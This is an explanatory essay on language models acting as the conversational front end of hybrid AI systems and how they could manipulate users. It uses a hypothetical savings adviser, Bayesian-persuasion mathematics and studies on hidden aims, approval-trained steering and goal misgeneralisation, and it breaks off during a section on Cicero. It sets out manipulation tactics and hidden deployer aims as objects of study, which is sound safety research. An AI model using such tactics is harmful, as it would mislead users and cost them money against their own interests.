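# Language models as the conversational interface of larger AI systems, and the risk that they manipulate their users

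## Language interfaces, hybrid systems and the meaning of manipulation

A hybrid AI system joins a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to other components such as a planner, an optimiser, a predictor or a database. The language model is the system's language interface. It turns users' requests from ordinary words into something the other components can process, and reports the results in prose. A back-end module is a component that produces plans, predictions or recommendations without talking to the user. The deployer is the company or person who puts the system into use and writes its instructions.

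Users act on what they read in a language interface, and most of them have no other way to see what the back-end module computed. Many of these interfaces cannot move money or sign contracts, so the main safety question is whether they could manipulate people by changing their beliefs or actions in ways that bypass their judgement. Answering it requires knowing where in a conversation influence can enter, and what separates manipulation from ordinary explanation and advice.

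### Why a language model stands at the front

Companies have long used optimisation software to decide matters such as which supplier should serve which factory. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, gave two reasons for adding a language model to this software rather than replacing the software with one. The language models of the time could not solve large allocation problems, and the business staff who depended on the answers often lacked the training to query the software themselves. A planner who wanted to know why an order had gone unfilled might have to ask a manager, who asked an engineer, who wrote new code and ran the optimiser again.

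Their system, OptiGuide, shortens that chain. Microsoft used it in the supply chain of its Azure cloud business. Suppose the manager of a coffee company asks what would happen if supplier 1 could no longer ship to roastery 2. The language model writes code that adds this restriction as a constraint. A separate safeguard checks the code and, if it finds a fault, stops the process or tries again. The solver computes a new plan, and the language model turns the output into a short answer that compares the new cost with the old. With GPT-4 as the language model, the system averaged 93 per cent accuracy over five test scenarios. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, similarly separated planning from talking.

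### Acting through tools and acting through people

A language model can cause a payment in two ways. If the deployer has connected it to a payment tool, it can issue the command itself. If not, it can persuade the account holder to make the payment.

Safeguards on a language model's tools do little about persuasion. If the model makes payments through a tool, an engineer can cap their size, require a second signature or disconnect the tool, and each command leaves a log entry with a definite meaning. If the model persuades a user to make the payment herself, the bank's records show only that she authorised it, not whether she understood the reasons for it or gave in to pressure. Someone could read the conversation, but would have to judge which sentences were fair argument.

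### A savings adviser, step by step

A hypothetical savings adviser consists of a portfolio optimiser and a language interface. Real designs come close to this. *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (2025) describes one. When a user says she prefers safer assets this month, the system changes the numbers that represent her attitude to risk, and the optimiser works from the changed numbers.

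The client has £50,000. The optimiser can divide it between a savings account that pays a certain 2 per cent a year and a share fund with an expected return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent (in roughly two years out of three, the fund returns between −14 and +26 per cent). To find the best division it needs one fact about her, namely how much she dislikes risk. Economists express this as a number, risk aversion, written γ; a higher number means a more cautious person. If w is the fraction of her savings in shares, the optimiser looks for the w that gives the highest value of

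score = 0.02 + 0.04w − ½ × γ × 0.04 × w²

The first 0.04 is the average extra return on shares. The second is the square of 20 per cent, the usual measure of risk. The score is the certain return that the client would consider as good as the risky portfolio. With these figures the best w is 1/γ, so a client with a γ of 5 should have a fifth of her savings in shares.

Now suppose that her true γ is 5 and the interface records something else.

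| Recorded γ | Amount in shares | Average gain per year | Result if shares fall 30% | Certain gain she would find equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | £10,000 | £1,400 | −£2,200 | £1,200 |
| 2 | £25,000 | £2,000 | −£7,000 | £750 |
| 1.25 | £40,000 | £2,600 | −£11,800 | −£600 |

The optimiser has made no mistake in any row. Yet leaving everything in the savings account would give her a certain £1,000, so when the interface records her γ as 2, the adviser leaves her worse off, by her own standards, than no advice would. The opposite error, recording a γ of 5 for a client whose true γ is 2, costs that client the equivalent of £180 a year, compared with £450 for the cautious client recorded as bold.

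The interface can get a client's γ wrong because of the questions it asks. Few people know their γ. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) lists three existing ways to find it: ask the client to name it, watch which of several ready-made portfolios she picks, or infer it from her past investments and correct the result with a survey. According to the paper, naming a number requires a full grasp of the concept and may provoke an emotional response. So the interface asks about something more familiar, such as how she would feel after losing a fifth of her savings. If it asks about her retirement in twenty years but never about the house deposit she needs in two, her honest answers will make her seem more willing to take risks than she is.

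Designers can use a formula to choose which questions a system asks. In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) score each possible question by how much uncertainty the answer should remove, weighted by how strongly the missing number affects the optimiser's result. A deployer could just as easily rank questions by which answers lead to products with higher fees, and the client would have trouble telling the two interviews apart.

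Her answers then have to become numbers or constraints. "I'd be unhappy, but I suppose I could wait" might mean 5 or 2. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that when a value is missing, the translating model can stop, silently adopt a default or guess, and that a plausible guess produces working code that solves a different problem. *VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a whole formulation may run without errors and still fail to carry out the intended task. According to *PEARL* (2026), systems that write the entire formulation in one pass often invent constraints.

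The problem remains even when users answer accurately. Sadeghi and colleagues took 1,723 benchmark problems, hid important numbers from the descriptions, and let their system question a simulated user that always replied with the true value. The final result matched the benchmark in 27.0 to 87.6 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Using a weaker translation model lowered the match rate by 28 to 55 percentage points on the datasets where they tried one. Real clients, who hesitate and contradict themselves, would presumably make the task harder.

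Language models also differ in their default tolerance for risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), three families of models filled in investor questionnaires, and Gemini came out moderate, Llama more conservative and GPT moderately aggressive. The study did not test what happens when a model fills gaps in a client's record, but if an interface filled them with its own defaults, the client's portfolio would depend partly on which model the deployer had bought.

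Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested how accurately a language model records people's investment preferences. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had prepared company data and no optimiser behind it. Sixty participants each played investors described in written profiles. On average, the model captured 70 per cent of the preferences in the profiles, compared with 85 per cent for a human expert. For a risk-taking investor, it captured 53 per cent, compared with the expert's 89 per cent and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some errors arose because participants had confused financial terms. In other cases, the model's record contradicted what the participant had told it. Because the model was small and the sessions took place in late 2024, these error rates are weak evidence about current models.

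Participants then discussed four shares with the adviser and ranked them, and the researchers compared each ranking with an expert's. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Participants scored 0.481 when the adviser had recorded their preferences mostly correctly, 0.110 when it had no record, and −0.228 when its record was mostly wrong. The groups were small, but the pattern fits the table above, where bad information about the client did more damage than no information.

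Even when γ is recorded correctly, the interface has some freedom in what it recommends, because portfolios near the best one score almost as well. The best portfolio for the cautious client holds £10,000 in shares, but one with £7,500 or £12,500 is worth only £12.50 a year less to her. The interface could recommend any of these and truthfully describe it as close to the best, so a check on the quality of its advice would hardly detect a steady lean towards more shares.

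The selection of options can steer users much further than that. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to do this. In the decoy effect, a third option makes one of the other two more attractive. For example, a portfolio with 50 per cent in shares looks moderate next to one with 90 per cent. Defaults take effect when a person expresses no preference, and cherry-picking leaves out facts that would count against an option.

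The interface's wording can also affect what a client chooses. The portfolio with £25,000 in shares gains £2,000 in an average year. It also loses £3,000 or more in about one year out of six, if returns follow the usual bell curve. Both sentences are true, but a client who reads only the first will probably choose differently from one who reads only the second. Wording can also overstate certainty. The fund's expected return of 6 per cent is an estimate, and an interface that writes "will return" presents the optimiser's average as a guaranteed result. Tone may matter as well. In a study by Takayanagi and colleagues, 31 participants compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. They were more willing to use the extroverted one (5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), although their rankings after talking to it agreed less with the expert's.

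Finally, the client may object that half her savings in shares feels like too much. The interface could treat this as new information about γ, run the optimiser again and show her what changes, much as OptiGuide does with what-if questions. Or it could try to overcome her objection by telling her that most people her age take more risk than this, that inflation will erode her savings and that the offer closes tonight. A printed brochure cannot respond to her doubts. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that in a live exchange a system can adjust its tactics to each reply, and that over a long conversation the steps can be small enough to escape notice.

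Clients can't be relied on to notice these problems. Participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' study gave nearly the same ratings for trust, usefulness and satisfaction to an adviser that had been given their preferences and one that hadn't. Only their ratings of the information provided differed reliably. The participants were playing a role and had none of their own savings at stake, so people with real money to lose may be more attentive.

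### What counts as manipulation

Many of the savings adviser's possible failures are plain errors, and the client is sometimes persuaded by good advice. El-Sayed and colleagues offer distinctions for sorting these cases, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes those distinctions measurable. The definitions below follow both.

| Term | Meaning | With the savings adviser |
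|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them | Arguing for the portfolio with half in shares, by whatever means |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject | Giving both the average gain and the loss in a bad year |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason | Frightening her about poverty in old age so that she signs today |
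| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief; one form of manipulation | Claiming that the share fund has never had a losing year |
| Coercion | Forcing a choice by threats or by closing off the alternatives | Blocking withdrawals until she buys the fund |
| Nudging | Arranging the options so that one becomes more likely, while all stay open | Ticking one portfolio in advance |

Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client about her body in the same session. They also exclude from rational persuasion any argument made in terms the listener cannot follow. On that view, a savings adviser that answered a worried client with a correct lecture on covariance matrices would be manipulating her while appearing to reason with her.

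Nudging is the most awkward case for a language interface. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as related to but distinct from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list changes to the choice environment as a mechanism of persuasion and rate the risk as intermediate, because some arrangements exploit biases to draw attention away from the most important facts. An interface cannot avoid arranging choices, since it has to present some portfolio first. A reasonable test is whether the arrangement helps the client find what matters to her or makes it harder to see.

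Personalisation and sycophancy should be distinguished from manipulation. Personalisation means adapting a message to what is known about the user. El-Sayed and colleagues place it at the low end of their risk scale because good advice includes choosing reasons relevant to someone's situation, though personalisation can also make a manipulative message more effective. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic savings adviser would praise the client's plan to put everything into one company, and she might trust it more as a result.

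Writers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's 2019 definition, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, describes manipulation as "intentionally and covertly" influencing a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) leaves intent out of its broader definition of AI persuasion. It cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. His belief changed even though Google had no wish to convince him and it is unclear what it would mean for the model to have an intention of its own.

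El-Sayed and colleagues quote the definition of manipulation that includes intent, but leave intent out of their own. They define an output as manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues restore the word "deliberately", but they measure how often certain tactics appear in a model's text, which does not test for intention.

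A definition of manipulation that requires intent may miss an interface that pressures clients only because pressure earned good ratings during training. A definition based only on method could cover a clumsy sentence that accidentally plays on fear of loss, and leaves it less clear whom to blame. For testing a language interface, the method-based definition seems more useful, because the client's reasoning suffers in the same way whatever the intent. Intent still matters for legal responsibility and for deception, which is deliberate by definition.

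Experimenters can partly avoid this difficulty by giving a model a hidden aim, meaning a goal that the interface pursues in a conversation without disclosing it to the user. For example, a bank might instruct its savings adviser to move clients into the share fund and not to mention the instruction. The aim is then known to exist because it is written in the deployer's instructions. Hidden aims that arise in training, without any instruction, are much harder to establish.

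### Harm, propensity and efficacy

El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to make up her own mind. Outcome harm comes from the resulting belief or action, such as a financial loss.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur alone. If the savings adviser frightens the client into the portfolio that suits her best, it has manipulated her without harming her finances. She may also lose thousands without being manipulated, if the adviser makes an honest error in recording γ and then explains the resulting portfolio clearly and fairly. This second case is easy to overlook in a hybrid system because the conversation contains no pressure or falsehood. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes depend heavily on circumstances (advice to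 count calories helps one person and endangers another), while the text of a conversation can be inspected.

Akbulut and colleagues define a measure for each kind of harm. One measure, propensity, is how often a model uses manipulative techniques under given conditions. They calculate it as the share of responses that contain at least one of eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, setting groups against each other, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. A second language model counts these responses, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of human raters.

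Efficacy is how much a conversation changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group. Measuring it requires human participants, and the measure does not distinguish manipulation from fair argument, since either can change a person's mind. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their version persuasive efficacy. The result also depends on the control group. Theirs read a set of cards that argued for one side, so their figures show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is less than the conversation's full effect. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy in their study, so a low score on one does not guarantee a low score on the other.

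### Points, standard deviations and odds ratios

Researchers report the effects of persuasion experiments in three main forms. An invented trial of the savings adviser illustrates all three. Clients state what percentage of their savings they would put into shares, before and after they either talk with the adviser or read a neutral leaflet.

The simplest measure is a difference in points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the leaflet group moves on average from 20 to 22 and the conversation group from 20 to 30, the conversation has an effect of 8 points. This does not mean that it persuaded 8 per cent of the clients. The conversation may have shifted every client a little, or it may have shifted one client in ten by 80 points and the rest not at all. The second case would be far more alarming for a savings adviser.

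To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If clients' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 8 points equals 0.32 standard deviations. In a group of like-minded clients with a standard deviation of 10, the same 8 points would equal 0.8. A large result can therefore come from a strong effect or from a group whose answers vary little.

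Odds ratios suit outcomes that either happen or do not, such as buying the fund. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 per cent of the leaflet group buy, their odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25; if a third of the conversation group buy, their odds are 0.5. The odds ratio is 0.5/0.25 = 2, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The share of buyers rose by two-thirds in this example, so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean twice as many buyers. A rise from 60 to 75 per cent also gives an odds ratio of 2, and a rise from 1 to 2 per cent gives almost exactly the same ratio. Readers therefore need the starting rate as well as the ratio to know how many people changed what they did.

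Akbulut and colleagues also use odds ratios for beliefs, which requires a cut-off. They count a belief as flipped when a participant crosses 50 to the side the model argued for. In a test that asked clients to divide their money between a safe fund and a risky one, a move from 49 to 51 would count as a flip, but a move from 10 to 49 would not.

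## Theoretical arguments that a system which only talks can still act through people

Early work on AI safety mostly concerned machines that act directly, such as robots. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues call these delegate agents and contrast them with language agents, whose only actions are pieces of text. They dispute the view of Amodei and others (2016) that recommendation and speech systems have relatively little potential for harm. An older debate concerned "oracle" AIs, which would match or exceed human intelligence but only answer questions. Armstrong and others concluded in 2012 that oracles might be safer than unrestricted systems but would still be dangerous.

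### From words to effects

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that any AI that only answers questions can still be viewed as an agent that acts indirectly, because its answers inform the decisions of users, who act in the world.

The next premise is that developers select a language model's behaviour rather than write it line by line. They try many variations, in training or in product tests, and keep those that score well. If the score depends on what users do next, variations that change what users do will tend to score better. Suppose a bank tests two versions of its savings adviser, and version A sells the share fund to 20 clients in 100 while version B sells it to 25. If the bank keeps the version that sells more, it will keep version B, whether the five extra clients bought because it explained the fund better or because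 it frightened them. The bank could therefore select a manipulative adviser even if nobody there wanted one and the adviser had no concept of persuasion.

Selection can also happen within a single conversation. *Artificial Influence* points out that a system can generate many candidate replies and send the one most likely to persuade, as a politician might choose among speechwriters' drafts.

A system restricted to text can affect the world through the people it talks to. The restriction still has value, because the person who has to carry out an action can refuse. Kenton and colleagues also accept that a system with fewer kinds of action is arguably safer and seems easier to control.

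The two premises establish that the system will influence people, but not that it will manipulate them. If the share fund is good for most clients and easy to explain, selecting for sales may simply produce clear explanations. The argument for manipulation needs two further premises, that manipulation sometimes achieves the outcome more easily than honest argument and that the score does not penalise it. Kenton and colleagues support the first by pointing out that it can be easier to convince someone of a simple lie than of a complicated truth. The second depends on what the developer measures, and a score based only on sales does not penalise frightening a client.

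Their definition of manipulation reflects this concern with selection. A system manipulates a person if her response benefits the system and comes about because the system bypassed her reasoning, put her in a faulty state of mind, or made her face a penalty for not complying. The system benefits when it does better on its objective, usually the score that developers used in training, so the definition does not require intent. Suppose the savings adviser overstates the fund's past returns and the client buys because she believes it. If its developers scored it on sales during training, this counts as manipulation. If they scored it only on how accurately it recorded clients' preferences, the overstatement did not raise its score and was an error. The authors admit that the definition covers some cases that many people would not call manipulative, such as graphic warnings about smoking.

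### Four origins of a hidden aim

In a hybrid system, a user's response may serve an objective that lies outside the language model. A hidden aim can come from the deployer's instructions, the back-end module's objective, training on users' approval, or a goal that the model acquired unintentionally, and each source needs a different fix.

The simplest case is an aim that comes from the instructions. If the bank has told its adviser to favour the share fund, it can remove that aim by rewriting the instructions. Replacing the language model would probably achieve little, since the new model would receive the same instructions.

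The back-end module's objective is the formula that the module maximises. Suppose the manager of the share fund pays the bank a commission of 1 per cent a year on whatever clients invest, and the bank adds this to the optimiser's score, so that a pound for the bank counts as much as a pound for the client. The formula becomes

score = 0.02 + 0.05w − ½ × γ × 0.04 × w²

The best share of savings to put in the fund rises from 1/γ to 1.25/γ. The language interface now tells the cautious client, whose γ is 5, that £12,500 in shares is best for her, when the right figure is £10,000. The bank collects an extra £25 a year and the client loses the equivalent of £12.50. The interface has reported the optimiser's answer faithfully and may have received no information about the commission, so the bank has to change the formula to remove the aim.

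Recommendation systems raise a similar concern. According to *Artificial Influence*, a system scored on how well it predicts users' choices could improve its score by making users more predictable, for instance by showing them more extreme material. The paper describes a simulation in which a recommender shifted users' preferences away from their natural course, but says it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

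Training a language model on human approval gives it the aim of steering people. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind they liked. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluator, and so favours outputs that steer people as well as honest ones. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a robot that was trained to grasp a ball using human judgements of its performance. It learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball, which fooled the people judging it.

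A savings adviser might similarly reassure clients, who would rate the conversation highly that day and discover the cost years later. To fix this, the developer would have to change the training signal and retrain the model. Kenton and colleagues suggest that someone other than the user could rate the conversation, since the user may already be under the model's influence. Researchers have since tested the danger directly by training models on user feedback.

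A model can also acquire a goal that nobody rewarded on purpose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment by Shah and others in which a system learned to collect apples and protective shields in a game with monsters. When the researchers moved it to a version without monsters, it kept collecting shields. The score had been correct, but during training, picking up shields had gone along with scoring well. Similarly, an AI adviser trained during a long rise in share prices might learn to move clients into shares rather than to find the portfolio that fits each one. As long as prices kept rising, a score based on clients' returns would reward both habits.

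Here the instructions, the optimiser and the training score could all be sound. The fault lies in the language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. Developers would need to find situations where the intended goal and the accidental one lead to different behaviour, and retrain on those, but they may miss some. In a maze game that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also cite, a system learned to head for the corner where the cheese usually was, and kept doing so even when researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training.

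Whichever of these was responsible, the client would see an adviser that keeps coming back to the share fund. A tester with access to the components could narrow down the cause by running the same clients through the system with neutral instructions, and then with an optimiser whose formula the tester has checked. If the system still favours shares after both changes, the preference probably comes from the language model. Telling approval training apart from an accidental goal would be harder, because both affect the same parameters.

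### Selling to clients who reason correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a persuader can gain a great deal even when the listener reasons well and knows the persuader's aim. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and the judge knows it. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report every result honestly. The judge updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Although she knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can get her to convict 60 per cent.

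The same numbers apply to the savings adviser. Suppose a fund suits 30 clients in 100, and a client buys it if she thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that it suits her. Without advice, each client puts the chance at 30 per cent, so nobody buys. If the interface truthfully tells every client whether the fund suits her, 30 buy.

Now suppose the interface recommends the fund to all 30 clients it suits and to 30 of the other 70. A client who receives a recommendation knows that the fund suits half of the 60 who received one. Her chance is exactly 50 per cent, so she buys. The remaining 40 clients learn for certain that the fund does not suit them. The interface has doubled its sales, and no client has made a mistake in reasoning.

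The general result takes a few lines. Let p be the fraction of clients whom the fund suits and t the probability at which a client is willing to buy, with p below t. The interface recommends the fund to every suited client and to a fraction q of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the fund suits a client who receives a recommendation is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

She buys as long as this is at least t. The largest q that satisfies the condition is

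q = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

and the fraction of clients who buy is then

p + (1 − p)q = p + p(1 − t)/t = p/t

No other policy can sell to a larger share of clients. Each client who buys must believe that her chance is at least t. Correct beliefs must average p across all clients, so if a fraction s of them buy, s × t cannot exceed p, and s cannot exceed p/t. When p is at least t, everyone buys without advice, and an interface designed only to maximize sales does best by revealing nothing.

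The table shows how sales fall as clients demand more certainty, with p fixed at 30 per cent.

| Certainty a client demands (t) | Unsuited clients who receive a recommendation | All clients who buy | Buyers whom the fund suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 29% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 11% | 37.5% | 80% |

Suppose the fund is worth £500 to each client it suits and costs every other buyer the equivalent of £500, which is why clients demand a 50 per cent chance that it suits them. If the interface tells everyone the truth, the 100 clients gain a total of £15,000. Under the policy that maximises sales, 30 clients gain £500 each and 30 lose £500 each, so the total gain is zero, the same as with no adviser.

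This does not depend on the particular figures. If a suited buyer gains G and an unsuited one loses L, buying becomes worthwhile when the probability of being suited reaches t = L/(G + L), where the expected gain is zero. The policy leaves every buyer with a probability of exactly t, so on average clients lose the entire benefit, pG, that full disclosure would have given them.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the persuader chooses what evidence to gather, so an interface doesn't have to know which clients are unsuited and pick among them. It could conduct an interview that every suited client passes and that three in seven unsuited clients also pass, perhaps because no question covers the house deposit those clients need in two years.

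The result rests on strong assumptions. Clients know the interface's policy and that the fund suits 30 per cent of people like them. The interface also commits to that policy, so it cannot depart from it after seeing a client's answers. Without commitment, an interface that earns a fee on every sale would recommend the fund to everyone. Clients would expect this, learn nothing from a recommendation and stop buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who can commit does at least as well as in any other form of communication with the same rational listener, so p/t is an upper limit for such listeners.

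Commitment is fairly plausible for a language interface, since the deployer can run the same model with the same instructions for every client. It is much less plausible that clients know the policy, because they seldom get to see it. If they wrongly believe that the adviser recommends the fund only to people it suits, the adviser can recommend it to all 100 and all 100 will buy. The limit of p/t therefore does not apply to clients who misunderstand how their adviser works.

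The interface in this example does not manipulate anyone if manipulation means bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. It uses no pressure, and a client who knows the policy holds no false beliefs. A reviewer who read the conversations one at a time would find nothing to object to, and could find the problem only by comparing recommendations across many clients with an independent judgement of whom the fund suits.

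### Models without goals

One objection to the claim that a language model could pursue a hidden aim is that it may have no aims at all. A model trained only to predict the next word of a text has no evident reason to prefer one state of the world to another. Supporters of "role architectures" want to keep models from developing such preferences. They would divide a large task among models, or copies of one model, that each play a narrow role such as proposing a plan, criticising it or explaining it. Each would work on a short task with set inputs, and people would make the important choices. A model in such a role could make serious mistakes without having any long-term purpose.

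Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a related argument about language agents. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they use the term for a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in ordinary English. They doubt that the model inside such a program could secretly pursue goals of its own, because it has no information about how the program is built or about its own role in driving an agent, and its parameters stay fixed while the program runs. To carry out a long-term plan, the model would have to store the plan in the program's memory, where people could read it.

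Both arguments mainly concern goals that a model acquires by accident. If the bank instructs its adviser to push the share fund, the aim is written in ordinary English, where the bank's staff can read it but the client cannot. The language model also needs no goals of its own if the commission is in the optimiser's formula. After approval training, a model can keep the habits that raters rewarded without having any preference about the world.

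The conditions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on also fit a planner inside a larger program better than an interface. An interface's instructions usually identify the user as a client and specify what it can offer her. It can press her to buy within a single conversation, without a secret memory or a plan that lasts for weeks.

Dividing the work can still reduce the danger. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a less advanced model could grade each plan and block dangerous ones. In the savings adviser example, a separate model could compare each explanation with the optimiser's output before the client sees it. This would catch an interface that misreports that output, but not an optimiser whose formula includes a commission.

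### People who resist

Persuasion also depends on people's willingness to be persuaded. *Artificial Influence* gives several reasons why an AI might be worse at persuasion than a person. It lacks the body language that helps people earn trust, and it has no first-hand experience (a language model cannot taste the food in the restaurant it reviews). Many people also distrust new technology and the companies behind it. But the paper also notes that a machine does not tire, has no social reputation to protect and costs little to run, so it can continue a conversation for as long as the user will. Only measurement can show whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages, and researchers have begun to measure how much users resist persuasion in real use.

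The persuasion model suggests that resistance will reduce the influence without removing it. In the table above, clients who demand 80 per cent certainty buy half as often as those who demand 40 per cent, but some of them still buy a fund that doesn't suit them. Ignoring the adviser completely would prevent that, but clients whom the fund does suit would miss a good investment. The group as a whole would gain nothing, the same result as following the sales-maximising advice.

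Even a small effect on each person can matter when one system talks to many people. An adviser that changes the decision of one client in 100 changes 10,000 decisions among a million clients. A human salesperson with the same success rate would need several lifetimes to talk to that many clients.

### Predictors with nothing to gain

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" designed so that the premise about selection would not hold. Developers would train the system to explain a fixed body of data and estimate how probable various statements are, instead of training it to please people or bring about results. If no score depends on how users respond, nothing in training favours influence over accuracy.

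The proposal has to deal with forecasts that change the events they forecast, a problem known as performative prediction. Suppose the savings adviser publishes the probability that the share fund will close within a year. If it publishes 5 per cent, clients stay calm and the fund has a 5 per cent chance of closing. If it publishes 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Either forecast would be correct if the adviser published it.

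Now suppose that developers score the forecasts against what happens, using the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the fund closes, 0 if it survives). For a correct forecast x, the average penalty is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

The penalty is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. Training that minimises the penalty would favour the alarming forecast, which destroys the fund, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. The system needs no desire to harm clients. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) states the general problem that a predictor scored on actual events can, at least in principle, improve its score by picking whichever self-fulfilling answer scores best.

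Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this danger in the 2025 paper and offered several defences. The training data would stay fixed, so the system would never be scored on what happened after someone read its forecast. Each question should have only one correct answer, so the system could not choose among self-fulfilling ones. The system would keep no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues also expected training to favour simple explanations of the data over ones that contain a hidden agenda, because the agenda makes an explanation longer. An explanation ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less probable before the system looked at the data.

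They also suggest asking how likely an event would be if nobody saw the answer. That question removes the incentive in the fund example, but the answer may be less useful to clients, who do see the forecast and can make it wrong by reacting to it. A second copy of the system would therefore judge whether revealing the answer could cause harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* instead has the predictor report a set of values when a question has several self-fulfilling answers. In the fund example, the set would presumably include both 5 and 99 per cent. Someone would still have to explain this set to clients, and the order and emphasis of the explanation could affect which outcome the clients bring about.

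In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues turn the proposal into a formal argument. They call a predictor "disinterested" if training gives it no incentive to bring about one outcome rather than another through its predictions. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. They argue that a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm. Very few possible predictors do this, and a training process that ignores the consequences of answers does not directly select for them.

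Several parts of the argument have not yet been tested in practice. For example, one important step relabels the training data to distinguish "someone claimed that this fund is safe" from "this fund is safe". The paper gives requirements for that step but no complete method. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

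The argument also covers only the predictor. LawZero, the research organisation behind the proposal, says in a summary that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor, among other things. The design does allow the surrounding code to withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. This check would cover the sale of unsuitable funds only if someone included it among the specified harms.

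In a hybrid system, such a predictor would be the back-end module, and users would still talk to a language interface. If the bank trained that interface on sales, it could receive honest estimates of which clients the fund suits and still recommend the fund to all of them and to three in seven of the rest. The clients would then be no better off than with no advice, even though the predictor had no hidden aim.

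## Cicero: a language model that spoke for a planning program

In 2022 Meta built Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy against people. A planner chooses the moves, and a language model negotiates with the other players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains how the two parts exchange information, and Meta released the code. Outside researchers could therefore compare what the language model told people with what the planner then did.

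### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and the more of them a player holds, the more armies and fleets she can keep. A player who captures 18 wins. Otherwise, the surviving players can agree to a draw, or the game stops at a turn limit and each player scores according to the centres she holds.

Every turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. All the players then submit their orders simultaneously, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. An army can support another player's attack, and an unsupported attack usually fails against a defended position. Players therefore need allies, but each ally has a reason to betray the others eventually.

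### One turn, from prediction to message

Cicero starts each turn by predicting what everyone will do. Meta obtained records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, 40,408 of which included the players' conversations, and trained a model to imitate the players. Given the board and the messages so far, this model estimates how likely a human player is to give each possible set of orders. If England has just promised to leave the English Channel, the estimate for that move goes up.

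An imitation model can pick up accidental links between words and moves, and it does not ask whether keeping a promise would benefit the player who made it. The planner corrects for this with piKL, a method that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced. It assumes that each player chooses a policy π, a list of probabilities for the orders she might give, that maximises

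value = u(π, others) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the score the player can expect from π, given the other players' policies. The policy τ is the imitation model's forecast for that player. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. It is zero when they match and large when π favours orders that people would rarely give. λ sets how heavily the formula penalizes departures from human habits.

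If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best π gives each set of orders a probability proportional to

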